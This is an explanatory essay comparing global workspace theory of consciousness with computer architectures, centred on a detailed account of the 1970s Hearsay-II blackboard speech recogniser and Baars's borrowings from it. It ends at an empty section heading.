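# Blackboard programs, operating systems and message buses as global workspaces

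## What global workspace theory requires of a system

The psychologist Bernard Baars set out global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness, in a 1988 book. In this theory, the mind consists of many specialised processes, most of them working in parallel and outside awareness, and one small shared store called the workspace. Contents from the specialised processes compete to enter the workspace. The workspace broadcasts the winning content to all the other processes, and the person is conscious of that content for as long as it stays there. Baars took much of the design from Hearsay-II, a speech-recognition program of the 1970s. Since 1998, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux and their colleagues have developed a version that ties the workspace to a particular network of neurons.

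The basic account describes an arrangement of parts without specifying any kind of tissue, so computers might already contain the same arrangement. A blackboard program is a set of independent programs that solve a problem together by posting and changing hypotheses in a shared data structure. An operating system is the software that runs a computer's other programs and divides the processor, memory and devices among them. A message bus is a shared channel through which many components exchange messages without a separate link between each pair. All three have something in common with a workspace, but whether any of them has enough in common depends on what the theory requires, and people who take the theory seriously disagree about that.

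### Many specialists and a narrow stage

The specialised processes are usually called modules. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives everyday examples in *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?*: one process turns the sound of a familiar language into words, another turns the intention to type a word into finger movements, and another retrieves the names of ancient Chinese philosophers from memory without also retrieving German ones. This work stays hidden, but once the name "Zhuangzi" has arrived, the person can say it, type it, reason from it, picture the man or try to memorise the name for an exam. To be in the workspace is to be widely available in this way.

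In the lecture course *Qu'est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux ?*, Dehaene (2026) uses a car's low-fuel light to contrast people with machines. A driver who notices the light is aware that fuel is low, while the car, which has detected the same fact, presumably is not. Dehaene explains that current machines consist of special-purpose programs and databases, so one program can hold information that the others don't use, and that in the human brain this is the mark of unconscious processing. The driver can use the information to change the route, tell a passenger or remember where petrol is cheap, whereas in an ordinary car the sensor's reading does little more than switch on a lamp.

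The workspace is also narrow, so very little of what goes on in the modules at any moment enters it. If an experimenter shows a different picture to each eye, the viewer sees the two pictures alternately. If two items appear in quick succession, a person who attends to the first often misses the second, an effect that psychologists call the attentional blink. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, count both effects among the findings that the theory explains especially well.

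### Access, experience and what a condition proves

Following Ned Block, philosophers distinguish two senses of "conscious". A state is access conscious when its content is available for reasoning, speech and the control of action. It is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like to be in it, as with hearing birdsong or having an itch. The brain's regulation of hormones is conscious in neither sense.

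Global workspace theory suits access consciousness almost by definition, because broadcasting a content makes it available. Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, note that the theory's supporters typically present it as a theory of access. They read it as a theory of phenomenal consciousness, as do Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, reasoning that access and phenomenal consciousness may coincide or even be the same property. Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues (2020), in *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis*, are more guarded. They use "consciousness" to mean conscious access unless they specify otherwise, though they also repeat the suggestion that global availability is "what we subjectively experience as a conscious state". The dispute remains open. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), some hold that the theory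 doesn't explain why broadcast should come with any experience, and its proponents answer that global availability is central to what people mean by experience in practice.

An engineer can trace whether a piece of information reaches every part of a program, but concluding that the program has experiences takes a further premise. Butlin and colleagues adopt one such premise, computational functionalism, as a working hypothesis. It holds that performing computations of the right kind is necessary and sufficient for consciousness, whatever the hardware. Moving information around isn't enough even for access consciousness, which means availability for the rational control of action. Butlin and colleagues point out that the theory can therefore explain access consciousness only in a system that is a rational agent, and much of the software that moves information around is not one.

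It also matters whether a condition is necessary or sufficient for consciousness. A system that fails to meet a necessary condition cannot be conscious, but one that meets it may still be unconscious. Any system that meets a sufficient condition is conscious. Schwitzgebel argues that global workspace theory is correct only if everything in the workspace is conscious and nothing outside it is.

There are doubts on both counts. Some people believe that they feel their feet in their shoes all day, even when they aren't attending to them, and so much background sensation would hardly fit into a small workspace. Others suspect that these people feel their feet only when they check, and are reasoning like someone who thinks the refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever they open the door. Conversely, a speaker's wish to impress colleagues may shape an entire talk without occupying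 the speaker's mind from moment to moment, which looks like wide influence without consciousness. Even if research settled all this for human beings, or for all vertebrates, Schwitzgebel sees no evidence in prospect that would extend the result to octopuses or computers.

How far to extend the theory is therefore a choice. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) describes two interpretations, which the philosopher Jonathan Birch labels "cautious" and "ambitious". On the cautious interpretation, a global broadcast network is sufficient for consciousness in healthy adult humans, and nothing follows about anything else. On the ambitious interpretation, competing modules together with global broadcast are evidence of consciousness in any system that has them, so only this interpretation gives a reason to examine an operating system.

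### The four conditions

Butlin and colleagues divide the theory into four conditions, which they describe as progressively stronger:

1. The system has several specialised subsystems, the modules, that can work in parallel.
2. It has a workspace of limited capacity, which creates a bottleneck, and a mechanism of selective attention that decides what gets through.
3. Whatever is in the workspace is available to every module.
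4. Attention depends on the current state of the system, so that the system can use the workspace to query one module after another in the course of a complex task.

Global workspace theory requires little of the modules themselves. They need not be closed to outside information, and their functions need not be fixed before training. The important requirement is the process that brings them together. The workspace must also hold less than the modules can collectively supply. Because this limit is relative, even a very large store could satisfy it if the modules produced more than it could hold.

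The workspace must broadcast its contents to all modules, which excludes the large class of systems in which information flows only one way. For example, suppose a camera and a microphone feed a narrow middle layer, which feeds a motor and a loudspeaker. This machine has modules and a bottleneck, but no broadcast. The contents of the middle layer would also have to flow back to the modules that process camera and microphone input and influence their processing, forming feedback loops.

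Butlin and colleagues illustrate the condition of state-dependent attention with the example of planning a dinner party. The host looks in the fridge, recalls earlier occasions, imagines how a dish would taste and how the guests would get on, weighs the options and decides. Throughout, the workspace holds the goal and interim conclusions, and its contents at each moment determine which module contributes next. The host could not plan this way if the strongest incoming signal always got attention. Psychologists call attention bottom-up when it is driven by the strength of a signal and top-down when it is driven by the system's current concerns, and a workspace needs both for a task like this.

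Butlin and colleagues treat the four conditions as indicators. A system that meets more of them is a better candidate for consciousness, but they do not claim that meeting all four would prove it conscious. They also leave some questions open, including how to assess a system with several partial workspaces, and whether a content becomes conscious when it enters the workspace or only when other modules use it.

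### A more permissive list

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini want more than indicators. They ask what would be both necessary and sufficient for phenomenal consciousness if the theory is true, and they arrive at this:

1. The system contains a set of modules that process information in parallel.
2. The modules' representations compete to pass through a bottleneck into a workspace, and both the activity of the modules and the state of the workspace influence the outcome.
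3. The workspace maintains and manipulates these representations, in part so as to make them more coherent with each other and over time.
4. The workspace broadcasts the results back to sufficiently many of the modules.

| Feature | Butlin and colleagues | Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel modules | Required | Required |
| Size of the workspace | Less than the modules' joint capacity | No limit, though entry is through a bottleneck |
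| Who receives the broadcast | Every module | Sufficiently many modules |
| Top-down attention | Required | Required, together with bottom-up attention |
| Processing inside the workspace | Not specified | Required |

They reach the list by two routes. The first is to ask what a workspace is good for. They find that it helps a creature rank information by importance, keep a coherent picture of the world, coordinate its modules and correct its errors, and they retain the features those tasks require, including processing inside the workspace. The second is to imagine a conscious being, change one feature and ask whether it would still be conscious. They argue that a person whose working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand would be conscious of vastly more, so a small workspace cannot be essential. Adding one module that could send to the workspace but not receive from it would surely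 not make a conscious system unconscious, so broadcast to every module cannot be essential either.

The argument about memory is weaker than it looks, because ten thousand items is still a limit. Butlin and colleagues require only that the workspace hold less than the modules can jointly supply, which would presumably remain true of the enlarged mind. The argument about the extra module succeeds, but it relies on the word "sufficiently", for which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini supply no number, so any machine with a patchy broadcast remains open to dispute. More generally, each thought experiment starts from a being that everyone agrees is conscious and removes one feature. That can show that the feature is dispensable in a creature that has everything else a human being has, but it shows much less about a machine that has only the features on the list. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini admit to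 weaker intuitions about top-down attention and coherence, and allow that others might leave those out.

### Ignition

The neural version of the theory is stricter. Dehaene and Changeux hold that a content enters the workspace by ignition, a sudden, self-sustaining spread of activity that suppresses competing contents. Their 2005 paper, *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, simulates this in a hierarchy of four brain areas. Every stimulus, however brief, sent a short pulse of activity into the two lower areas. If the stimulus lasted longer than a threshold, the activity also reached the two higher areas. These sent back signals that amplified their input, creating a loop that sustained itself. Only the neurons coding for that content stayed active, and they inhibited the neurons coding for competing ones.

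Mashour and colleagues report that, about 200 to 300 milliseconds after a stimulus appears, human brain activity begins to differ between trials where the person sees the stimulus and trials where the person misses it. An unseen stimulus can still produce a long train of activity, but it fades without the jump known as ignition. According to *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, another study from Dehaene's circle, a visual content becomes conscious if and only if perceptual areas represent it explicitly, the representation is strong and lasting enough to reach a wider network, and that network ignites.

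Other theorists in the same broad family do not require the jump. The philosopher Daniel Dennett compared consciousness to fame, which comes in degrees. Schwitzgebel mentions a phenomenon that fits this view. Under some visual illusions, people say that one object looks smaller than another of the same size, yet open their fingers equally wide to grasp either. The information that guides the hand is not fully available to speech, so it seems to be famous in only part of the mind. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini drop ignition on the grounds that coherent action and efficient processing do not plausibly depend on this particular kind of neural activity. Butlin and colleagues do not list ignition among their four conditions either.

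Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) tested the neural version in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Advocates of the two theories first agreed on predictions, and the researchers then recorded the brain activity of 256 people looking at pictures. Workspace theorists had predicted ignition in the prefrontal cortex when a picture disappeared, but it was generally absent. The prefrontal cortex also carried information about a picture's category but not its identity. The results went against central claims of integrated information theory as well. Because the experiment concerned where and when these processes occur in the brain, its results count against the neural version but bear only indirectly on the computational core, which is the part a computer could share.

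A computer could also have a kind of ignition, since a runaway loop does not require neurons. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) treats ignition as a measurable quantity in artificial systems, a sudden, non-linear jump in the activity of the workspace. Such a jump is easy to produce, because any program that either writes a value or does not write it has an all-or-nothing step. In the ignition that Dehaene and Changeux describe, the receiving areas also help to sustain a content while it suppresses its competitors. A program can select a single content without either process.

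### How the choice of version decides the verdict

Schwitzgebel observes that if the simplest version of the theory is correct, a conscious machine is easy to make. A self-driving car would be conscious if it had several input modules, several output modules, a memory and a central hub through which they all shared information. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* mentions an even smaller system that meets the theory's functional criteria, a network of two outlying neurons and a small recurrent workspace. Critics use such cases against the theory in what is known as the small model objection.

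A design by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini shows how much depends on the wording of the requirements. They start from an existing simulation of a virtual town called Smallville, where a language model, a program that generates text, generates the characters' thoughts. A single long file holds each character's perceptions, beliefs, desires and plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini judge that these characters fail their conditions, because everything enters the file without competition. They therefore propose separate modules for perception, for beliefs, and for desires and plans. At intervals, a function selects fifty representations to enter a central workspace. The ten most salient perceptions enter automatically, and beliefs and desires fill the other forty places according to their importance, recency and relevance to the situation. The workspace makes plans from what it receives and sends the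 results back to the belief module and the module for desires and plans.

This system meets the requirements on their own list, and they conclude that it would be phenomenally conscious if the theory is correct. It does not meet all those on Butlin and colleagues' list, because the workspace sends nothing back to the perception module. It is even further from meeting the neural version's requirements, because the fifty top-ranked items enter the workspace together and no single content spreads, sustains itself and suppresses the others.

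A verdict on a piece of software therefore means little unless we know which requirements the software meets and which it misses. The answers to four questions show this for each mechanism in the following sections.

- What is scarce? Without a shortage there is no bottleneck, and the shortage has to be one of room for contents. A shortage of processor time or of wiring is a different thing.
- What competes? In the theory the competitors are contents that parallel modules have produced. In a computer they may turn out to be requests, tasks or signals.
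- Who receives the winner? It may be every module, a good number of them, or only the one that asked.
- Does the winner affect the next selection? If it does not, the system cannot use one module's answer to decide which module to consult next.

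## How the Hearsay-II speech program worked

Researchers at Carnegie-Mellon University built Hearsay-II between 1973 and 1976 with funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency. DARPA's speech programme aimed to produce a system by 1976 that recognised connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and misunderstood fewer than one sentence in ten. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues (1980) describe the finished program in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*. Users asked spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts, such as "What has McCarthy written since nineteen seventy-four?", and the program turned each question into a database query. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and a grammar with categories such as author, topic and year. On average, 17 different words could follow any given word.

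Speech is hard to recognise because every step from sound to meaning is uncertain. If the first word of a phrase could be "till" or "tell", the second is "Bob", and the third could be "rings" or "brings", the phrase has four possible readings. Knowledge of sounds, vocabulary or grammar can rule out some readings, but nobody can predict which kind will help most at a given point in a sentence. The team therefore wrote a separate program for each kind of knowledge and let the state of the problem determine which program ran next.

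### The blackboard and its hypotheses

These separate programs are the knowledge sources, and the blackboard is the data structure through which they cooperate. In the version of September 1976 it had seven levels. The lowest held measurements of the sound and the highest held the database query. The recognition itself took place on the five levels between them:

| Level | What a hypothesis proposes | How it arises |
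|---|---|---|
| Segment | A short stretch of sound and the speech sounds it may be | From the measurements |
| Syllable | A class of similar syllables | From segments |
| Word | A word of the vocabulary | From syllables, or from a prediction by the grammar |
| Word sequence | Words that probably stand next to each other | From words |
| Phrase | A sequence that the grammar permits | From a word sequence, or by adding a word to a shorter phrase |

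A hypothesis is an interpretation of one part of the utterance at one level. It records the level, a label such as the word "flying" or the syllable "ing", the part's start and end times, and a credibility rating, which runs from 0 to 100 in the published example. Links connect it to the hypotheses that support it.

Erman and Lesser (1975), in *A Multi-Level Organization for Problem Solving*, list more fields for each hypothesis in an earlier design. These include how much computation the hypothesis has already received, how much more the knowledge sources recommend, and a summary such as "verified" or "rejected". Some links mean that the higher hypothesis needs all of the lower ones, as a phrase needs all its words, and others mean that any one of them is enough. A link can also count as evidence against a hypothesis.

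Two hypotheses compete if they are incompatible interpretations of the same part of the utterance. The blackboard stores both. According to Erman and Lesser (1978), the 1976 version of Hearsay-II never deleted a hypothesis. A losing hypothesis stayed on the blackboard but received no further work, whereas ignition, in Dehaene and Changeux's account, actively suppresses rivals.

### Knowledge sources

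Each of the 13 knowledge sources in the 1976 version consists of two programs, a condition and an action. The condition checks whether the blackboard contains something the knowledge source can use, and the action then creates or changes hypotheses. For example, the condition of the knowledge source that proposes words checks for new syllable hypotheses. The condition of the one that calculates credibility ratings checks for any new or changed hypothesis, at any level.

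No knowledge source calls another directly or contains information about which others exist. Adding a hypothesis about a syllable is enough to start the word program. This independence let the team, which wrote about 40 knowledge sources in three years, add, remove or replace them without rewriting the rest.

The knowledge sources also did a lot of work that never appeared on the blackboard. In an early version, the program that analysed grammar built its partial analyses there. Erman and Lesser report that it ran about a hundred times faster once the team gave it its own internal data structure. Checking whether a predicted word matched the sound had taken ten to a hundred runs of a knowledge source, each of which left its results on the blackboard. The 1976 version did the check in one run. The blackboard ended up holding mainly results that other programs needed. The knowledge sources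 resemble the modules of global workspace theory in this way, since the modules' internal work is also hidden.

### One cycle of the program

The scheduler is the part of the program that decides what runs next. It keeps queues of waiting activities, each of which is either a condition program due to check the blackboard or an action program due to change it. One cycle goes like this:

1. The scheduler calculates a priority for every waiting activity.
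2. It takes the activity with the highest priority out of the queues and runs it.
3. If this is a condition program and it finds what it needs, it adds one or more action programs to the queues.
4. If it is an action program, it changes the blackboard. A component called the blackboard monitor detects the change and queues the condition program of every knowledge source that has registered for changes of that kind. The monitor also updates a summary of the state of the search.

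The cycle then begins again. In practice, more than 200 activities were often waiting at once.

Registration saves a lot of work, because without it the system would have to keep running every condition program to check whether anything relevant had changed, a method known as polling. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues say in a footnote that their arrangement "changes a polling action into an interrupt-driven one", and that the gain is greatest when there are many knowledge sources. The condition program also receives pointers to the hypotheses that changed, so it can start its search there.

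A change to Hearsay-II's blackboard puts an entry in a queue. The knowledge source that made the change runs to its end, and the new entry may wait a long time or never run. This is weaker than an ordinary interrupt, a signal that makes a processor suspend its current work and run a handler. Hearsay-II also notifies only the knowledge sources that registered for the change, which counts against calling it a broadcast.

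Erman and Lesser found that all this monitoring accounted for only about 4 percent of a run. It made changing the blackboard take 12 times as much computation as reading it, but the program read the blackboard 29 times as often as it changed it. Maintaining the queues and calculating priorities took another 5 to 7 percent of the run.

### How the scheduler set priorities

The scheduler has to evaluate actions before running them, because running them all to see which ones help would take far too long. When a condition program finds hypotheses that satisfy its condition, it therefore gives the scheduler a stimulus frame, which is the set of those hypotheses, and a response frame, which roughly describes the changes the proposed action will probably make to the blackboard. For the program that proposes words, the stimulus frame contains a particular syllable hypothesis, and the response frame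 specifies new word hypotheses in a time period that includes that syllable.

Because every knowledge source supplies these descriptions in the same form, the scheduler can compare a proposal about syllables with one about grammar without built-in information about either program. It combines the two frames with the summary of the search, which includes the credibility and duration of the best hypotheses at each level and in each part of the utterance, and the amount of processing since they appeared. If a strong hypothesis does not soon become part of a larger one, the system can treat it as less credible. Duration can outweigh credibility, as in the example below, where the word "Feigenbaum" with a rating of 80 is a better candidate to extend than "Reddy" with a rating of 85 because it covers much more of the utterance.

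Two of the knowledge sources influence the search without interpreting speech. They set targets for how many words and word sequences the others should propose. If progress stalls, they can change the targets so that the others post candidates that at first seemed too weak.

Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues call the whole procedure selective attention, and they define its purpose as allocating limited processing cycles to the most important and promising actions. The scarce resource is therefore processor time, not room on the blackboard. Actions compete for that time directly, while hypotheses compete indirectly, because an action's priority depends heavily on the hypotheses it would work on.

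The winning activity affects the next selection because it changes the blackboard, which creates new activities and alters the priorities of old ones. This comes close to the state-dependent attention that Butlin and colleagues require.

### "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?"

This question took 2.25 seconds to say. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues trace how the program processed it in 39 steps, most of which are a single run of one knowledge source. The names in the question, like the others in the vocabulary, belong to researchers whose work might be in the database.

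The program begins by working straight up the levels. It divides the sound into segments and compares each with 98 stored patterns. It then proposes syllable classes, typically three to eight rivals for each position, and looks them up in its dictionary. By step 5 the blackboard holds 90 words, of which only four are correct: "are", "by", "and" and "Feldman". The program has not yet proposed "any" or "Feigenbaum".

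Ratings of single words are not very reliable, so in step 6 a knowledge source looks for words that could be neighbours according to both the grammar and the recording. It posts four starting points, which the team called islands:

- "are", at the beginning of the utterance (rating 97)
- "and Feldman", at the end (90)
- "eight" (85)
- "Shaw and Marvin" (75)

All four are grammatical, and the program now tries to extend them. The grammar allows 292 words after "are", and comparing them with the sound rules out 277. Of the remaining 15, "Reddy" has the highest rating, 85, while the correct word, "any", has only 65. Adding these two words to the island produces "are Reddy", rated 91, and "are any", rated 86.

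The scheduler does not pursue either phrase yet, because the ratings of the added words are not high enough. It tries the other islands instead. Attempts to extend "eight" soon fail. The grammar allows 100 words before "and Feldman", and 24 of them match the sound well enough to be kept. The best is "Feigenbaum", rated 80. The new phrase, "Feigenbaum and Feldman", has a rating of 85 and covers two thirds of the utterance. The scheduler works on this phrase for the next nine steps.

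The program tries "by", "about", "cite" and "not" before this phrase. The resulting phrases have almost equal ratings but differ in which words can precede them. Only "what" can precede "about Feigenbaum and Feldman", and it matches the sound very badly, with a rating of 10. But "any" can precede "by Feigenbaum and Feldman", and it is already on the blackboard from the earlier work on "are". In step 25 the program adds "any" to the phrase. The same knowledge source detects that "any" is also the last word of "are any", and it merges the two phrases into a complete sentence with a rating of 85.

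The first complete sentence is not always the best one, and "are Reddy" still has a higher rating. The program therefore discards several dozen hypotheses that are unlikely to lead to anything better, and spends ten more steps on the rest. It extends "are Reddy" to "are Reddy cited by", but the only word that fits next has a rating of 30. The phrases "are Hugh" and "are you" do no better. With nothing promising left, the program accepts the complete sentence and converts it into an instruction to narrow the current list of publications to those by Feigenbaum and Feldman.

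"Any" started 20 points behind "Reddy" but won because it connected two islands that the program had reached from opposite ends of the sentence. "Shaw and Marvin" was on the blackboard from step 6 onwards, but the scheduler never ran the queued action to predict its neighbours. So a hypothesis could be on the blackboard, available to every knowledge source, without the program ever taking it further.

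### What the scheduler contributed

At the end of 1976 the team tested Hearsay-II on 23 sentences that were new to it. All came from one speaker, who had already provided 20 to 30 sentences for training. The program produced the wrong database query for 9 percent of the test sentences, and got at least one word wrong in 19 percent. Since 9 percent of 23 is only two sentences, that error rate is a rough estimate.

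The improvement over the previous version is much clearer. The January 1976 version, with a vocabulary of just 250 words, failed on more than 90 percent of sentences. It had the same kind of blackboard and scheduler but substantially different knowledge sources, so the architecture alone was evidently not enough to make the program work.

The team also measured what the scheduler contributed. They called its strategy opportunistic, meaning that it used the best data and most promising methods available at each moment. For comparison, they repeatedly ran all the condition programs and then every action these had proposed, without ranking them. The word-for-word error rate was 29 percent with opportunistic scheduling and 48 percent without it, and the opportunistic version needed less than half the processing time. This test used a different configuration of the program, so its error rates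 are not comparable with those for the 23 sentences.

In another experiment, working outwards from islands gave 33 percent errors, while working from left to right gave 53 percent. But two other laboratories in the DARPA programme, Stanford Research Institute and Bolt Beranek and Newman, found that islands were worse than some forms of left-to-right search. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues think this was because those laboratories started from single words. Hearsay-II started from sequences of words, which had more reliable ratings, and it too did worse with single-word islands.

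Reliability also explains why opportunism failed at the lower levels. Earlier versions had processed segments, syllables and words opportunistically, moving up or down a level whenever something interesting appeared. The team found that this was harmful. Even at the word level, the program's first proposals included only about 75 percent of the words spoken, and a correct word ranked between fourth and fifth on average, against about 20 incorrect alternatives. A scheduler that pursues the best-rated hypothesis will waste much of its time if that hypothesis is usually wrong.

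The 1976 version therefore completed all the segments before starting on syllables, and all the syllables before starting on words. Erman and Lesser conclude that selective search is worthwhile only if the ratings are reliable and there are either very many alternatives or each one takes a lot of work to examine. Hearsay-II combined a fixed, unselective stage at the lower levels with attention at the higher ones. Global workspace theory makes a similar division between early perceptual processing and the workspace, though the engineers arrived at theirs by finding out what reduced errors.

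### Harpy did better without a blackboard

Carnegie-Mellon also produced Harpy, a speech recogniser by Bruce Lowerre and Raj Reddy that did the same task as Hearsay-II with the same vocabulary and grammar. In the official comparison of September 1976, Harpy misinterpreted 5 percent of sentences and Hearsay-II 9 percent. Harpy needed 28 million instructions for each second of speech, compared with 85 million for Hearsay-II. Harpy was the only system in the programme that clearly met DARPA's target.

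Harpy finds almost everything it needs in one network, which another program prepares beforehand, rather than having independent knowledge sources contribute to a shared store while it listens. That program first turns the grammar into a network of words, in which every path from start to finish is a permitted sentence. It then replaces each word with a smaller network of its possible pronunciations and adjusts the places where words meet. For this task, the finished network had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours to compute. Harpy recognises a sentence by finding the path that best matches the sound.

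Harpy goes through the segments from left to right, keeping a set of partial paths. At each segment it extends every path, adds up how well each one has matched so far, and drops those that score too far below the best. It therefore keeps many paths when their scores are similar and few when one is clearly ahead. It has to examine only about 3 percent of the nodes. This is also a kind of selection by competition, but Harpy has no specialised programs to receive the winning path.

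Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues give three reasons for Harpy's greater accuracy. Harpy ran efficiently enough to keep paths that contained a few poor matches, so it was less likely to discard the right one. It had better rules for how sounds change where words meet, though Hearsay-II could have used the same rules. Its developers had also tested and tuned it much more thoroughly. Only the first reason has much to do with the architecture, so the comparison is not a clean test of blackboards.

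It does show that a blackboard was unnecessary for this task. Once people understand a problem well enough to write down a complete method, a program that carries it out can save the time Hearsay-II spent deciding what to do next. Hearsay-II itself did this on a small scale when it matched words to the sound, using a miniature Harpy with a separate network for each word.

The argument for the blackboard was its flexibility. Harpy's method required all knowledge to be in one rigid form, and its network became very large as the language became more complex. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues expected Harpy to struggle with tasks that needed more varied kinds of knowledge. Performance is a poor guide to whether a machine has a workspace, since Hearsay-II and Harpy answered the same questions about equally well and only Hearsay-II had anything like one.

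### Running the knowledge sources in parallel

The designers intended the knowledge sources to run at the same time on many processors, but the working recogniser ran on a single time-shared computer, a PDP-10, and executed one activity at a time. Butlin and colleagues require modules that can work in parallel, so it matters whether the knowledge sources could have run that way.

Fennell and Lesser (1975) investigated this in *Parallelism in AI Problem Solving*. They modified an early version of Hearsay-II so that it ran as if it had several processors sharing one memory. They used eight knowledge sources, nearly all of them concerned with the lower levels, and a single recorded utterance. Their measure of speed-up was based on how many processors the program kept busy:

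| Simulated processors | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.98 |
| 4 | 3.84 |
| 8 | 4.36 |
| 16 | 4.20 |
| 32, without locks and with all the sound available at once | 11.96 |

The knowledge sources could evidently work in parallel, but with locks in place the benefit stopped growing at around eight processors. The real gain was also smaller than it appears from these numbers, because about half the running time went on work that only a parallel system needs, such as coordinating access to the blackboard. Fennell and Lesser calculate that the program needed a speed-up of two just to make up for this extra work.

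The main obstacle was locking. A lock reserves part of the blackboard for one program so that no other program can alter the data in the meantime. Many knowledge sources locked the whole region they might need when they started and released it only when they finished. At most 6 percent of requests for access led to a wait, but with 16 processors the average wait lasted about two seconds, nearly as long as a complete run of a knowledge source.

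The run with 32 simulated processors removed the locks, but it also supplied the whole recording at once instead of in the order of speech. In another experiment, with one more knowledge source, 16 processors and the locks still in place, supplying the recording all at once raised the speed-up only from 5.28 to 5.60. Most of the improvement in the larger run must therefore have come from removing the locks.

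The blackboard was a bottleneck of a sort, because programs had to wait for access to a region that another program had reserved. Whether a program had to wait did not depend on how credible its hypotheses were, whereas the bottleneck in global workspace theory selects among contents.

Erman and Lesser report that the system was just as accurate without locks. This was surprising because a knowledge source could now read a value, have another program change it, and then act on the old one. They explain that a change to the blackboard usually triggers the affected knowledge source again, so it recalculates its result from the new value. If an error remains, another knowledge source with different information may correct it, just as it would correct an error caused by noise in the recording.

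## What Baars took from blackboard programs and what he added

### The words and the evidence

Baars (1988), in *A cognitive theory of consciousness*, presents the workspace as something computer scientists already had. He argues that a large collection of specialists needs a central place to exchange information, which was then called a "global workspace", "blackboard" or "bulletin board". His sources for these names are a 1974 work by Raj Reddy and Allen Newell, Erman and Lesser's 1975 paper on the design of Hearsay-II, and a 1984 work by Hayes-Roth. A workspace in this sense is just a memory in which different systems can perform operations. It is global in the same sense as a global variable, which every part of a program can use.

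Baars has acknowledged the debt repeatedly. In *The Global Brainweb* (2003), an update on the theory, he credits Newell and his co-workers with first showing that such a workspace lets specialists solve problems that none could solve alone. He adds that they did not connect it with consciousness. The abstract of Baars (2005), *Global workspace theory of consciousness*, divides the credit in the same way. This simplifies the history of Hearsay-II. Newell co-wrote the 1974 work, but the 1980 account of the finished program has four authors, and he is not one of them. Baars was also not the first to see a model of the mind in the design. His own book mentions that Lindsay and Norman had suggested it in 1977.

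Baars added evidence about consciousness. He collected it by comparing mental events that are as similar as possible except that one is conscious and the other is not, a method he calls contrastive analysis. For example, someone who says a word silently and lets it fade can still recall it for about ten seconds, so the same word is first conscious and then unconscious. From many such pairs he drew up a list of differences. Conscious processes are slow, prone to error and happen one at a time, but they can have almost any content and can relate any two contents to each other. They are also consistent at any moment. A line drawing of a transparent cube can seem to face either of two ways, but nobody sees both at once. Unconscious processors are fast and narrow in range, and they can work in parallel and contradict each other.

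Baars then compared this list with a large committee of experts who share a blackboard, and found that the two matched on every point. Committees are slow because any member can object, and their discussions range as widely as their members' expertise. But Baars set the committee's rules himself. One of them, which Hearsay-II did not have, is that contradictory messages cannot stay on the blackboard together. Newman and Baars (1993) acknowledge that the limits and slowness of the conscious system are not modelled on any particular computer architecture. These features come from research on people.

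Baars also used the history of the speech project as a model of learning. In his account, the team improved the acoustic processor until it could solve on its own the problems that had once needed help from syntax and semantics, then dropped the shared workspace and built Harpy. He compares this with learning a skill, which takes conscious effort until a single specialised process can handle it. However, Erman and colleagues describe Harpy's network as including the grammar, so syntax was still necessary. A weaker form of the comparison still holds, because Harpy fixed in advance much of what Hearsay-II had to work out as it ran. Baars also writes that Hearsay-II understood almost 1,000 words from any male speaker, but the 1976 test used only one speaker.

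### A blackboard and a television station

When Baars first defines the workspace, he compares it to both a classroom blackboard and a television station, which work quite differently. Writing stays on a blackboard until someone wipes it off, many items can be on it at once, and people read whichever ones they want. A television station sends one programme at a time to every set, and a viewer who isn't watching misses it.

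Hearsay-II had a blackboard in this sense but no broadcast, since it notified only the knowledge sources that had registered for a particular kind of change. Newman and Baars nevertheless describe the artificial intelligence designs as sending the winning processors' "global message" back to all the others. Compared with Hearsay-II, at least, the broadcast is something Baars added.

Baars added broadcasting because nobody can know in advance which specialist will be able to help with a new problem. He compares this to looking for a lost child in a large city. The search should start near the child's home and school, but if that fails, broadcasting a message to everyone may help, even though only a few people will have anything to report. The task was easier for Hearsay-II's designers, who couldn't predict which syllable would matter in a given sentence but knew that the program that proposed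 words would need syllables. Registration is enough if a designer can list the kinds of information that each specialist uses, but there is no such list for a brain that meets entirely new problems.

Baars's evidence for broadcast comes from people and animals. If a loudspeaker clicks every time a single motor unit in a muscle fires, a person can learn to control that unit within half an hour, and some people have learned to produce drum rolls with one. In E. R. John's experiments with cats, a flashing light at first produced electrical activity throughout the brain, but after many repetitions the activity was confined to the visual pathways. Both findings fit the theory but don't prove it. The muscle training shows that a conscious signal can reach almost any part of the nervous system, but not that every conscious signal reaches all of it. Baars also has to assume that the cats were conscious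 of the light when it was new and later stopped being conscious of it.

Baars is even willing to replace the blackboard with megaphones. Each expert has one that everyone can hear, and switching it on switches all the others off. He calls this functionally equivalent to the blackboard. It broadcasts messages as a television station does, but it lacks the storage that the blackboard gave Hearsay-II. That program understood the question about Feigenbaum and Feldman because the phrase "are any" stayed on the blackboard while the scheduler worked on something else. With megaphones, the phrase would have been lost when the next expert spoke, unless somebody remembered it.

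*In the Theatre of Consciousness* (Baars, 1997) separates storage from broadcast. It describes a theatre whose stage is working memory, the short-term store in which people rehearse a phone number or picture a route. A spotlight of attention lights a small part of the stage at any moment, and only what is in the bright spot is fully conscious and reaches the audience of unconscious specialists. Hearsay-II's blackboard is more like this stage than like the 1988 workspace, and the hypotheses the scheduler is currently working on are the nearest thing to the bright spot. But the blackboard could hold dozens of words at once, far more than the seven or so separate items that Baars gives as the limit of human working memory.

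### Whether anything is in charge

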